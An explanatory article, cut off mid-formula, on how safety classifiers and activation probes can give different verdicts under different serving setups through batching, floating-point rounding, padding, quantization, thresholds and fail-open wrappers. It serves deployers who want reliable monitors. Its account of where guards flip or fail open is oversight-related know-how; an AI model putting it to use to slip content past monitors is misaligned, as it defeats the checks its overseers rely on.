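# Does a Safety Classifier Give the Same Verdicts Across Providers and Serving Setups?

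## What is a safety classifier, and when do two copies of it agree?

A safety classifier, or guard, is an AI model that labels a text as safe or unsafe, or as allowed or not allowed under a written policy. The text can be a user's request to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply or a whole conversation. Companies run guards alongside their main models because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every determined user. Engineers call a guard a monitor when it checks activity on a live system and can block, flag or escalate it. The verdict is the label the system finally acts on.

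Many guards have open weights, meaning the developer publishes the learned numbers that make up the model and anyone can download and run them. The same guard can therefore run in many places. For example, Meta developed Llama Guard 4, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* documents a copy that NVIDIA offers to its customers. A provider is a company that runs a model and sells access to it over an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. An endpoint is one provider's hosted copy of one model. A router passes each request to one of several providers. A fallback is the provider, model or rule that takes over when the first choice fails or has too much traffic.

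A safety classifier can give different verdicts on the same text even when the weights are the same, because its output also depends on the serving setup. The serving setup is everything else that can affect the output, including software, hardware, numerical precision and default settings. How much the setup matters varies with the kind of guard.

### Kinds of safety classifier

The best-known guards write their verdicts as text. Llama Guard 4 is a language model with 12 billion parameters, so it produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The prompt template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists categories of unsafe content, from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters, then gives the conversation, and ends with a request to assess only the last message. The first line of the answer must read "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", a second line names the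 violated categories. Deployers (the organisations that build the guard into their own products) may rewrite the list of categories.

Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", which the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. Strict mode counts such texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the version with 8 billion parameters reaches an F1 (a combined measure of how much harm a guard catches and how many of its alarms are correct) of 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On Aegis, another benchmark, strict mode scores higher, with 91.4 against 76.0. Two deployers can therefore get the same label from the same weights and act on opposite verdicts because they chose different modes, even without any differences in hardware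 or rounding.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the deployer's written policy and the content together, reasons through the policy in writing and then states a conclusion. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier isn't given the policy but infers one from thousands of labelled examples, so it has to be retrained for a new policy. Reasoning takes time and computation, and it adds a setting. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) lists low, medium and high reasoning effort, and two endpoints could differ in that alone. Some newer guards also take a policy but give shorter answers. The guard in Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) answers a policy question with yes or no. Musubi's small model, PolicyLM, scores several categories between 0 and 1 in one pass, according to Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM,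 and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*.

A classification head is a small final layer that outputs one number per label, so a model with one generates no text. An ordinary language model instead outputs one number for every token it might write next. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a detector for attempts to override a system's instructions, built on BERT, an older and much smaller type of language model. The detector has 86 million or 22 million parameters and labels text benign or malicious without a prompt template. Qwen3Guard also comes in a streaming version with two heads, one for the user's prompt and one that labels each token of the reply as it appears. To avoid false alarms, the Qwen Team flags a reply only when two tokens in a row are labeled unsafe or controversial.

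A probe is a small classifier that doesn't need a language model of its own. It is trained to read the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers that model computes as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google had put such probes into user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive because they add little computation to what the main model has already done. Accuracy used to be their weak point, but *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe of about 350,000 parameters caught 93.1% of harmful passages in recorded agent sessions, while a large language model reading the same sessions as text caught 72.7%. Both monitors were calibrated to flag at most 5% of benign sessions.

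A probe takes a particular model's internal activations as input, so it cannot be moved to another provider without that model. Any change in how a provider computes the model changes the probe's input, even if the probe itself stays the same.

The last kind is a general-purpose model with a prompt that tells it to act as a moderator. Kramár and colleagues gave Gemini models a fixed detection prompt and parsed the answer, without using a threshold. In the guardrail benchmark *Omni-UBench* (2026), two of the top three places went to general-purpose models with no training as guards. Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a prompted model in a cascade. The system passes text with a very low probe score, treats text with a very high score as harmful, and sends the rest to the prompted model, which takes more compute. With the prompted model deciding 8% of cases, the cascade made fewer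 errors than either component alone, although the error bars were wide.

### From text to verdict

Suppose a user asks a shop's chatbot, "How do I open a locked filing cabinet without the key?", and the deployer uses Llama Guard to check the message.

Software first wraps the message in the prompt template. Deployments can differ in which categories the template lists, whether it includes earlier messages, and whether it asks about the user's message or the chatbot's. Some guards get their whole task description from the template. Mozilla.ai's *Qwen3Guard*, a documentation page for a library that gives many guards a common interface, notes that this guard's chat template contains the classification instruction. A server that applied a different template would give the model the message without an instruction to classify it.

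A tokenizer then cuts the wrapped text into tokens and replaces each with an integer. Length limits apply at this stage. Llama Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens, and Meta recommends splitting longer texts and scanning the pieces in parallel. If a deployment cut off the excess instead, the classifier would never examine it. Software may also add filler tokens, called padding, to make texts the same length so that a machine can process them together.

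The tokens then go through the model's layers once, in what is called a forward pass. This involves an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and the computer rounds the results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different rounded result. Hardware, software, quantization (using fewer bits per number) and even how many other requests the server is handling can therefore change the output.

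The model outputs a logit for every token in the vocabulary, a raw number that is higher for more likely tokens. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the filing cabinet example, only two tokens matter much, "safe" and "unsafe". The software can let the model write one of them, in which case the verdict also depends on whether the software always picks the most likely token or draws one at random, weighted by probability. Alternatively, the software can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score without having the model write anything. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes this second method, using the probability of the first token as the score and a threshold to turn it into a yes-or-no decision.

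Changing the threshold alone can change many of a guard's verdicts. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested guards on instructions to a kitchen robot, including some that stated a harmful consequence as plain fact (the cat sits on the stove and will burn her paws, so turn on the stove). They first set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless chat messages. At that threshold, Llama Guard 3 flagged 33% of these instructions. With a threshold recalibrated on 71 harmless robot instructions, it flagged 84% of the same texts. The second threshold is less reliable because it depends on the one or two highest scores among those 71 instructions, but the increase shows that calling two copies "the same guard" means little unless their thresholds are also stated.

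Finally, software turns the model's output into an action, and its defaults can have opposite effects. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documents a wrapper that treats a text as unsafe if the generated answer contains the word "unsafe" and as safe otherwise. An empty or garbled answer therefore lets the text through, which engineers call failing open. The wrapper in Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard*, part of the same library, treats an answer without a readable verdict as a violation, which is called failing closed. Neither wrapper returns a score. Time limits raise the same choice. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presented software for running probes on live traffic in which the operator decides whether a probe that times out fails open or closed.

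### Flips, drift and margins

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and changed one serving setting at a time while holding the weights and the text fixed. Their definitions also apply to safety classifiers, but their measured rates do not transfer directly because their models sorted film reviews, news topics and emotions.

A flip occurs when the same text gets a different verdict after the serving setup changes, and the flip rate is the share of texts that flip. Score drift is how far the scores move, whether or not any verdict changes. Kasa and colleagues measure it as the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all labels, of the absolute changes in probability. With only two labels, this equals the absolute change in the probability of "unsafe". Flips also have a direction, and a flip from unsafe to safe may either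 let a harmful request through or correct a false alarm.

Ordinary quality measures can miss flips entirely. Take 1,000 texts, half of them harmful, and a reference deployment (a copy run under fully recorded settings) that gets 900 right. A second deployment gives the wrong verdict on 10 texts that the reference got right, and the right verdict on 10 that the reference got wrong. Accuracy is 90% in both, yet 20 verdicts differ, a flip rate of 2%. Suppose further that all 20 flips went from unsafe to safe:

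| | Reference deployment | Second deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts flagged, of 500 | 450 | 440 |
| Harmless texts passed, of 500 | 450 | 460 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Recall (harmful texts caught) | 90% | 88% |
| False positive rate (harmless texts flagged) | 10% | 8% |

The second deployment is more lenient, but the accuracy figure doesn't show it. Recall and the false positive rate do change here, but they would stay the same if the flips cancelled out within the harmful texts and within the harmless ones, so finding every flip requires comparing the verdicts text by text.

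Which texts are at risk? Suppose the logit for "unsafe" exceeds the logit for "safe" by 0.10 on the filing-cabinet question. If the software considers only these two tokens, the score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)),

which for a gap of 0.10 gives 0.525. At a threshold of 0.5 the verdict is unsafe. Now let another provider's copy compute a gap that is lower by 0.15. The gap becomes −0.05, the score 0.4875, and the verdict flips to safe. The score moved by only 0.0375, but it had only 0.025 to spare.

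A verdict can flip between deployments only if the score moves at least as far as its distance from the threshold, which is its margin. Let s be the reference score, s′ the score in the other deployment and t the threshold. If |s′ − s| is less than |s − t|, a score above t cannot fall far enough to reach t, and a score below t cannot rise far enough to reach it, so the verdict stays the same. Even a large movement does not flip the verdict if the score moves away from the threshold.

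Kasa and colleagues prove a version for any number of labels. A guard that chooses among three words, such as Qwen3Guard, would need this version when its verdict is the most probable word. The margin is then the difference in probability between the top label and the runner-up, and the label cannot change if the margin is more than twice the total variation distance. For two labels and a threshold of 0.5, the two rules are the same.

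Margins are relative to the threshold, so even a text with a high score can have a small margin. A text with a logit gap of 4 has a score of 0.982, and the same shift of −0.15 in the gap lowers the score to 0.979. This doesn't change the verdict at a threshold of 0.5, but it does at 0.98, which a deployer might choose to keep false alarms rare. Karne and Balaji found an extreme case in gpt-oss-safeguard, whose scores were clustered so close to 1 that the threshold for flagging 1% of harmless chats was within a hundred-millionth of 1.

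Applying the rule also requires knowing how far the score moves, and a deployer who sees a single endpoint knows at most the margin. In practice, one measures the movement on sample texts and treats predictions with small margins as suspect. Kasa and colleagues recomputed only the low-margin predictions under reference settings, 22% of a held-out set, and caught all 44 flips. That worked because the change was purely numerical. A change that alters the model's input can move scores much further. In some of the older-style models they tested, extra padding on the left shifted the position number of every word, and even high-confidence labels flipped.

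Guards that write out their reasoning have a similar weakness. A tiny numerical difference may change one word early in the reasoning, which may change everything after it, and the final score can end up near 0 instead of near 1. The rule still holds, but we can't assume the score will change only slightly.

Even where the rule applies, it keeps only the verdict the same, and the score can still change. If a score drops from 0.95 to 0.60, the text is still unsafe at a threshold of 0.5. But a deployer who blocks text scoring above 0.9 and sends anything between 0.5 and 0.9 to a human reviewer would handle it differently. In a cascade, the same drop could pass the decision to another model. Kasa and colleagues found settings that changed almost no labels but shifted probabilities by tens of percentage points.

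### Accuracy, repeatability and equivalence

A guard is accurate if its verdicts match the right answers. It is repeatable if one deployment gives the same verdict when it receives the same text twice. Two deployments are equivalent if they give the same verdicts as each other on the same texts. People often cite evidence about one of these properties as though it settled another.

A guard that called every text safe would give the same verdicts on every run and in every copy, but it would be useless. Kasa and colleagues excluded 22 of their 180 models for performing too close to chance, because a model that always predicts one label looks perfectly stable. Real guards can come close to this on some kinds of text. In Karne and Balaji's main test, the guard WildGuard flagged none of the 51 robot instructions that only implied harm, while human annotators saw harmful intent in 82% of those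 they checked. Two copies of WildGuard would presumably have agreed on nearly all of these instructions and both missed the implied harm.

Repeatable results on one setup also don't show that two setups agree. In every hardware and software configuration that Kasa and colleagues tested, running the same text under identical settings produced bit-identical logits, but changing a setting still changed labels. A deployer who gets the same answer from one endpoint a hundred times therefore still doesn't know whether another endpoint would give that answer.

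Comparing deployments takes more care when a guard can give different verdicts on the same text. Karne and Balaji ran gpt-oss-safeguard three times on each instruction, with a different random seed each time. Under one of their two policies, the three runs disagreed on 11 of the 51 instructions that stated a harmful aim outright. Two of those runs, picked at random, would differ on about seven of the 51, or 14%. Someone who sent these texts once to each of two providers and found seven disagreements might blame the providers for the guard's own variation. This case is severe because the threshold was so close to 1. Only one of the other 153 instructions in the set produced a split. Still, a comparison between deployments has to measure how often each disagrees with itself, and it needs enough texts to distinguish that rate from how often they disagree with each other.

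Equivalence is also different from quality, because a second deployment could flip many of the first one's verdicts and still be the better classifier. In the example of 1,000 texts, half of the 20 flips corrected mistakes. But flips are a problem for the deployer, because the threshold, the false positive rate and any promises to users are all based on tests of the first deployment.

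## Can server load change a verdict when the model and text stay the same?

Server load can change a verdict, but it rarely does when the classifier receives exactly the same text. A busy server processes requests in batches because this is far more efficient than handling them one by one. The size of the batch can change how the hardware rounds its sums, which slightly changes the classifier's score. If the score was already close to the threshold, the verdict can flip. In some serving software, the length or content of other people's requests can also affect the result, and those effects can be larger.

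### From server load to rounding

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. When a computer adds a very large number and a small one, the digits of the small one can fall off the end, so the order of the additions matters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that Horace He wrote for that AI company in September 2025, gives this example, in which 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

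(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to the huge number. In the second, the huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it gets 1004, which rounds to 1000. The same happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1000. If one processor core adds 1000 and 4 while another adds 4 and 4, the partial sums are 1000 and 8, and their total of 1008 rounds to 1010. Both are legitimate ways to add the same four numbers. The sums inside a language model are less extreme than this example, but they have thousands of terms.

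Thinking Machines Lab argues that the timing of GPU cores is not the main reason a server adds the same numbers in a different order from one moment to the next. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models, has many cores working at once. In the older explanation, each core adds its part to a running total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on which core finishes first. The operation that would do this, called an atomic add, is normally absent from a language model's forward pass. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave bit-identical results every time, even though the chip was using floating-point numbers and many cores. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests twice, it computes exactly the same outputs.

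But the set of requests does change. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. A large batch contains enough separate sums for every core to work on whole ones. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum between several cores and combines the partial results, as in the example with 1000 and the 4s. Load therefore determines the batch size, the batch size determines how the kernel splits the sums, and the split determines the rounding. The user can't see or control the load, so the endpoint looks random to them even though every step is deterministic. CPUs and other AI chips have the same problem.

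A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for a text does not depend on how many other requests the server processes in the same batch. Ordinary kernels are not batch-invariant. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results differed by up to 1,669. Each result was a sum of terms that ran up to about a million.

A server may also process a long text in several pieces, or reuse stored results for an opening it has already processed. Either can change how the kernel splits the sum in attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. Guards that receive the same long policy with every text are good candidates for reusing stored results.

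These tiny differences can change generated text. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

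### How far rounding moves a score

A guard that gives its verdict in the first token, or through a classification head, never uses its own output as input, so a small error can't grow in this way. Kasa and colleagues measured this simpler case. They trained three classifiers for each combination of four designs, three sizes and five datasets, 180 in total. One design was BERT with a classification head. Two others predicted a label as a word, much as Llama Guard does. The last, which they call fully generative, used GPT-2 (an early language model from OpenAI) to compute how probable the whole text would be under each label, and picked the label that gave the highest probability.

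At full precision (fp32, or 32 bits per number), changing only the batch shape flipped no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved probabilities by less than 0.001 percentage points. Under bf16, a common 16-bit format, the same kind of change moved one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points.

The bf16 format covers a wide range of sizes but has only seven bits for the digits after the leading one, so a logit near 20 can only take values that are 0.125 apart. In the filing-cabinet example, the gap between the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" was 0.10, which is less than one step.

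The 56.7-point movement is a maximum, and it didn't change the label. The classifier must have had more than two labels, because with only two, a movement of more than 50 points would have changed the label. Kasa and colleagues did observe 375 flips from batching under bf16, mostly when the top two labels were nearly tied. The flip rate was 30.6% when those labels' logits were less than 0.01 apart and 0.18% when they were at least 0.25 apart.

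Longer texts were less stable. The researchers cut 256 film reviews to different lengths and ran a fully generative classifier in bf16 on each review, alone and in a batch of 32. At 32 tokens, batching changed the logits by at most 0.41 and flipped two labels. At 256 tokens, the largest change was 1.53 and seven labels flipped. This design adds up a score for every token, so rounding errors can add up too. A guard that reads its verdict from one position doesn't accumulate errors in that way.

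Deployers who use thresholds will probably see more decisions change than the label flips suggest. Kasa and colleagues fitted decision thresholds at full precision, then switched to bf16 without refitting them, and 3.1% of the threshold decisions changed. Changing the batch size from 32 to 8 altered only 0.0004% of decisions across several hundred thousand pooled comparisons.

Probes that read a user's prompt also seem stable. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on the activations of three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then ran them on activations from other batch sizes (4, 8 and 16) and other precisions. At the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. When only the batch size changed, 0.14% of verdicts changed in bf16. In fp32, none of the 201,960 verdicts Khatri checked at the prompt and later positions changed.

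Another 16-bit format, fp16, has three more bits of precision than bf16. In Khatri's tests, changing the batch size disturbed the activations about an eighth as much with fp16 as with bf16. But fp16 can't represent numbers above 65,504. One of the three models, Gemma-3-4B, produced larger numbers, so its outputs became "not a number" and Khatri had to discard those runs.

### Padding and neighbouring requests

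Load can also change the model's input by changing how much padding, or filler, the server adds to a text. With static padding, the server pads every text to the same fixed length. With dynamic padding, it pads every text to the length of the longest one in the batch, so another user's long request can increase the padding added to a short one.

The filler can change the numbers that go into the model for the same words, even though the software marks it to be ignored. GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each position in the input, and some software counts filler on the left when it numbers the positions. A 20-token text padded to 64 tokens then occupies positions 44 to 63, counting from zero. Padded to 128 tokens, it occupies positions 108 to 127.

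Changing the padding had by far the largest effect of the individual request settings that Kasa and colleagues tested. It flipped 20.1% of the GPT-2 classifiers' labels and none of the labels from BERT, which is padded on the right. A wide margin between the logits protected less against padding changes than against rounding. Among two-label decisions with logits at least 4 apart, changing the padding flipped 51 of 46,006. Changing the precision, or moving to a quantized CPU setup, flipped none at that margin in 3.65 million comparisons.

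To check the cause, Kasa and colleagues trained new GPT-2 classifiers that numbered only the real tokens. Padding then flipped none of 25,986 labels. When they applied the old numbering to the same models, 5,769 labels flipped.

Most recent language models should not have this problem. Qwen3, the base of Qwen3Guard, uses rotary position encoding, in which only the distance between tokens matters, and it had no padding flips in 29,463 comparisons. If a guard has a classification head, though, software that takes the head's output from a fixed place in the padded batch may read a filler token instead of the last real one. Programming mistakes of this kind changed between 3 and 64 of the 64 test labels, depending on the model and the mistake.

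Neighbours can also affect a verdict when a server converts activations to 8-bit integers. The software divides each activation by a scale and rounds the result. Some software computes one scale for the whole batch from its largest value. Suppose the text being judged has an activation of 0.34. With a scale of 0.1, dividing gives 3.4, which rounds to 3 and represents 0.3. If a neighbour's larger values raise the scale to 0.2, dividing gives 1.7, which rounds to 2 and represents 0.4.

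Kasa and colleagues changed only the other texts in the batch and kept its shape fixed. With floating-point numbers, the output was bit-for-bit identical. When the whole batch shared an 8-bit scale, the proportion of GPT-2 labels that flipped rose from 2.1% in batches of 8 to 3.7% in batches of 256, while BERT's labels barely changed. This effect requires a scale that depends on the whole batch, so it does not occur when the software computes a separate scale for each request.

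Moving a classifier from a full-precision GPU to a cheaper CPU with 8-bit integers changes several things at once. In a test that combined these changes, about 0.3% of labels flipped for BERT and about 2% for each of the designs that predict a label word. The fully generative classifiers flipped 5.6% of labels on average, and the worst one flipped 39%. Quantization seems to be the main reason, because changing only the device flipped no labels in 128 comparisons for either BERT or GPT-2.

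The 39% figure is a poor guide to what would happen to a safety classifier. The 2% group is a closer match because Llama Guard reads its label from one position and doesn't compute the probability of the whole text under each label. The match is still imperfect because that group consists of small models that the researchers trained from scratch.

### Monitors that read generated text

A monitor that checks a chatbot's replies may get different text when the same request is repeated, because the chatbot also runs on a server. Rounding can change one word of the reply, and the chatbot continues from that word, so the monitor judges a different reply. A user who sends the same request twice could therefore see one answer blocked and the other let through, although this is not strictly a flip because the text has changed.

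Khatri found that changing the batch size in bf16 altered the first generated token for 2.1% of the texts. By the twentieth token, the two runs had different tokens for 25% of the texts. In fp32, no text diverged. The next table gives Khatri's figures for the share of probe verdicts that differed between two runs, pooled over changes in batch size and precision. The text is identical in both runs at the prompt, so the last two columns of the prompt row only separate texts by whether their replies diverged later.

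| Where the probe reads | All texts | Replies with matching tokens | Replies that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

While the replies matched, the probes stayed almost as stable as they were at the prompt. Nearly all the instability came from differences between the replies. Comparing accuracy alone would miss most of it, because at the twentieth token accuracy differed by only 0.31 percentage points between runs while 2.76% of verdicts changed. The changes were also nearly balanced, with 6,671 going one way and 6,813 the other.

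Khatri suggests running the finished reply through the model again under fixed settings before the probe reads it. This would make the probe's verdict on a given reply repeatable, but the chatbot could still write a different reply to the same prompt, which is the larger problem by Khatri's figures.

For a safety monitor, a changed verdict may be correct. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in one run and refuses in another, the monitor should give the two replies different verdicts. Khatri's probes detected sentiment and spam in the prompt, so the right answer stayed the same whatever the model wrote next. The tests also used small batches and only two tasks. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because their cases are harder and deployers set their thresholds to allow few false alarms.

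If a guard writes out its reasoning before its verdict, batching can change that reasoning too. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens across five models in bf16, counting only the steps before two runs had diverged. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, the rate was 0.48%. If each token carried that risk independently, about 62% of 200-token answers would diverge somewhere. Many of those differences would be harmless changes of wording, and how often they change a guard's verdict is unknown.

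### Refusals under batching

The closest evidence on safety decisions comes from chat models that refuse harmful requests. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran the same prompts under different batch conditions, with the model always outputting the most likely token. The test included ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions to show whether batching affected safety behaviour in particular or answers in general.

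In three small models, automated scoring found changes in 0.51% of the safety results and 0.14% of the results on ordinary questions. A single reviewer then read 63 apparent flips and judged only 17 to be genuine. In most of the others, the scoring software had counted a minor difference, such as a refusal in different words, as a change in behaviour. Correcting for this lowered the estimated safety flip rate to about 0.16%, but that figure is rough because it relies on one reviewer.

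The apparent safety problem also disappeared in a larger test of 15 models, where safety results flipped about as often as ordinary ones (the ratio was 0.94). The safety flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, with 159 flips from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Models whose answers changed more often under batching also had more safety flips, with a correlation of 0.909. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, since a refusal can't flip unless the text changes. Deployers can still count changed outputs as a first check, without having to label any of them.

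Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch, and found no overall effect. This result is weak, because the test could only detect differences of at least 4.7 percentage points and Kadadekar could confirm batch sharing from the server logs in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 flips, 28 were in the unsafe direction.

The clearest result about the cause comes from 55 prompts whose scores had changed in the earlier test. Kadadekar ran them again on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. With the standard kernels 22 of the 55 flipped, while with batch-invariant kernels none flipped and every answer stayed identical. Kadadekar had picked these prompts for being unstable, so 22 out of 55 is not a normal flip rate.

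None of these studies tested a dedicated safety classifier. Kasa et al. and Khatri used ordinary text tasks, and Kadadekar measured refusals by chat models. A guard that reads a fixed text and answers in one token would probably change its verdict on well under 1% of texts when only the load changes. This estimate could be wrong if many of the guard's scores lie close to its threshold, and there is much less reason to apply it to guards that reason at length.

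### Remedies and their costs

Computing everything in fp32 reduces rounding errors, but it takes twice as much memory as a 16-bit format, and Khatri had to move the two larger models to a bigger GPU to do it. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but does all the arithmetic in fp32. This saves memory but makes each calculation slower.

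Batch-invariant kernels keep the lower precision and add the numbers in the same order for every batch size. They are slower because they don't use the optimizations that ordinary kernels use for particular batch sizes. SGLang, another popular serving program, adopted this approach soon after the Thinking Machines Lab post, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. But one user's need for repeatable results can slow down everyone in the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed repeatable output. The server had to use the slower kernels for all 11, and total throughput fell by 56%.

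Newer work has reduced the slowdown. *Detent* (2026) describes faster batch-invariant kernels whose settings engineers tune to the expected traffic. Another approach keeps the ordinary kernels but always gives them a batch of the same shape, adding filler when there are too few requests. *CoRun* (2026) explains that this can work because, with many fast kernels, a text's result doesn't depend on its place in the batch or on its neighbours as long as the shape stays fixed. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape.

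Another option is to let the server run normally and check its output. LLM-42 recomputes every generated token under fixed settings and corrects any that differ. MarginGate, which Chu and colleagues propose, recomputes a token only when the top two candidates have similar logits. The overhead figures in the table come from different models and hardware, so only the three rows that Chu and colleagues measured are directly comparable.

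| Method | What was running | Extra time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early batch-invariant kernels | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests | 62% (42 seconds instead of 26) | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Batch-invariant matrix multiplication | Text classifiers, one forward pass | Roughly none for single texts, 30–50% for large batches | Kasa and colleagues |
| Tuned batch-invariant kernels | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B | 8–11% (median) | *Detent* |
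| Fixed batch shape | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | 5.4–6.9% | *BlockLock* |
| 16-bit weights, fp32 arithmetic (LayerCast) | Llama-3.1-8B | 354% | Chu and colleagues |
| Checking every token (LLM-42) | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | Chu and colleagues |
| Checking low-margin tokens (MarginGate) | Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | Chu and colleagues |

The classifier measurements are the most relevant to a guard that answers in one forward pass. Most of the other figures come from models generating long answers, where the server repeats the extra work for every token.

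MarginGate needs a separate threshold for each model. Chu and colleagues chose the lowest one at which every test answer matched the reference, which is good evidence that the threshold will work on new texts but doesn't guarantee it. The method saves the most when near-ties are rare. It recomputed 18.6% of tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, but 49.5% for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For that model it added 84.5% to the running time, while checking every token added only 72%. Their prototype restarts generation after each repair, so a better implementation might be faster. Still, the result is discouraging for guards that reason before they answer.

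A classifier that gives one score per text can use a simpler version, in which the deployer recomputes only the scores with small margins. In Kasa and colleagues' held-out test, recomputing 22% of texts caught all 44 label flips. With a fixed threshold of 0.8, which is closer to how many deployers use a guard, they recomputed only 4% of texts but missed 3 of the 21 changed decisions. They set the margin cut-off using few flips, so a deployer would want to calibrate it on far more texts.

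These methods address rounding but not the other problems. To stop inputs processed together from affecting each other, the deployer can use a fixed 8-bit scale, calculated in advance from sample texts. Kasa and colleagues found that this preserved quality. However, any activation beyond the scale's range is cut off at the maximum, so the sample texts need to resemble real traffic.

Numbering only the real tokens removes the padding problem. It also lets the server use shorter padding, which raised throughput to between 2.0 and 2.5 times its earlier level in Kasa and colleagues' setup. However, the developer has to train the model this way from the start. Changing the numbering only when serving an existing model lowered accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points. In a test of 15 fine-tuned GPT-2 models, this change made five give the same label to every text.

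Switching to batch-invariant kernels as a remedy can itself change verdicts. When Kasa and colleagues replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones at the same batch size, logits moved by up to 0.219 and 2 of 64 labels flipped for the fully generative classifier in bf16. A deployer who makes the switch should therefore retest the guard and readjust its threshold. Batch invariance also holds only within one combination of hardware and software, so two providers can still disagree when both use batch-invariant kernels.

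## How much does quantization change verdicts?

Quantizing a guard to 4 bits probably changes one to several percent of its verdicts, and quantizing to 8 bits usually changes fewer. These estimates come mostly from related models, because the few published tests of quantized guards report overall scores without counting changed verdicts. In one 4-bit test, more than 6% of a model's decisions changed while its accuracy stayed almost the same.

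### Rounding to a grid

Most open models store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization replaces each weight with a small integer, and a scale factor shared by a group of weights converts the integer back to an approximate weight. If the integers run from −7 to 7, which fits in 4 bits, and the largest weight in the group is 0.70, the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. Dividing a weight of 0.31 by the scale gives 3.1, which rounds to 3, so the model computes with 0.3. With 8-bit integers from −127 to 127, the scale is about 0.0055 and the same weight becomes 0.3087. A model with 8 billion parameters shrinks from about 16 gigabytes to 8 at 8 bits, and to a little over 4 at 4 bits.

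A single large weight can make the grid too coarse for the other weights in its group. If the largest weight were 7.0, the scale would be 1 and the weight of 0.31 would round to zero. Quantization software therefore uses small groups, often of 64 or 128 weights. NF4, a common 4-bit format, puts more of its grid values near zero, where most weights lie. Another method, GPTQ, runs sample texts through the model and chooses rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original.

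Engineers call these methods post-training quantization because they can be applied to any finished model. In quantization-aware training, the developer rounds the weights during training, so the model learns weights that still work after rounding. This takes training data and much more computation, so a company that only downloads and hosts a model will rarely do it.

A server can quantize activations and the key-value cache as well as weights. Software rounds the weights once, before any text arrives, but it rounds activations for every request, sometimes with a scale that depends on the rest of the batch. The key-value cache stores what the attention operation has computed for earlier tokens, and it takes a lot of memory when texts are long. Labels such as W4A16 give the number of bits for weights (4) and activations (16) but not for the cache, so two copies with the same label can still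 differ.

### Which verdicts flip

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) measured flips in models that pick the better of two answers. Eight were reward models, which score each answer and which developers use to train chatbots. Three were judges, ordinary language models prompted to choose "A" or "B". The researchers quantized each model's weights to 4 bits and compared its choices with those of the 16-bit original on 2,985 pairs of answers.

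They treat quantization as random noise. The original model has a margin m, the quantized model has a margin of m plus some error, and the decision flips if the error pushes the margin past zero. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ, then

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ),

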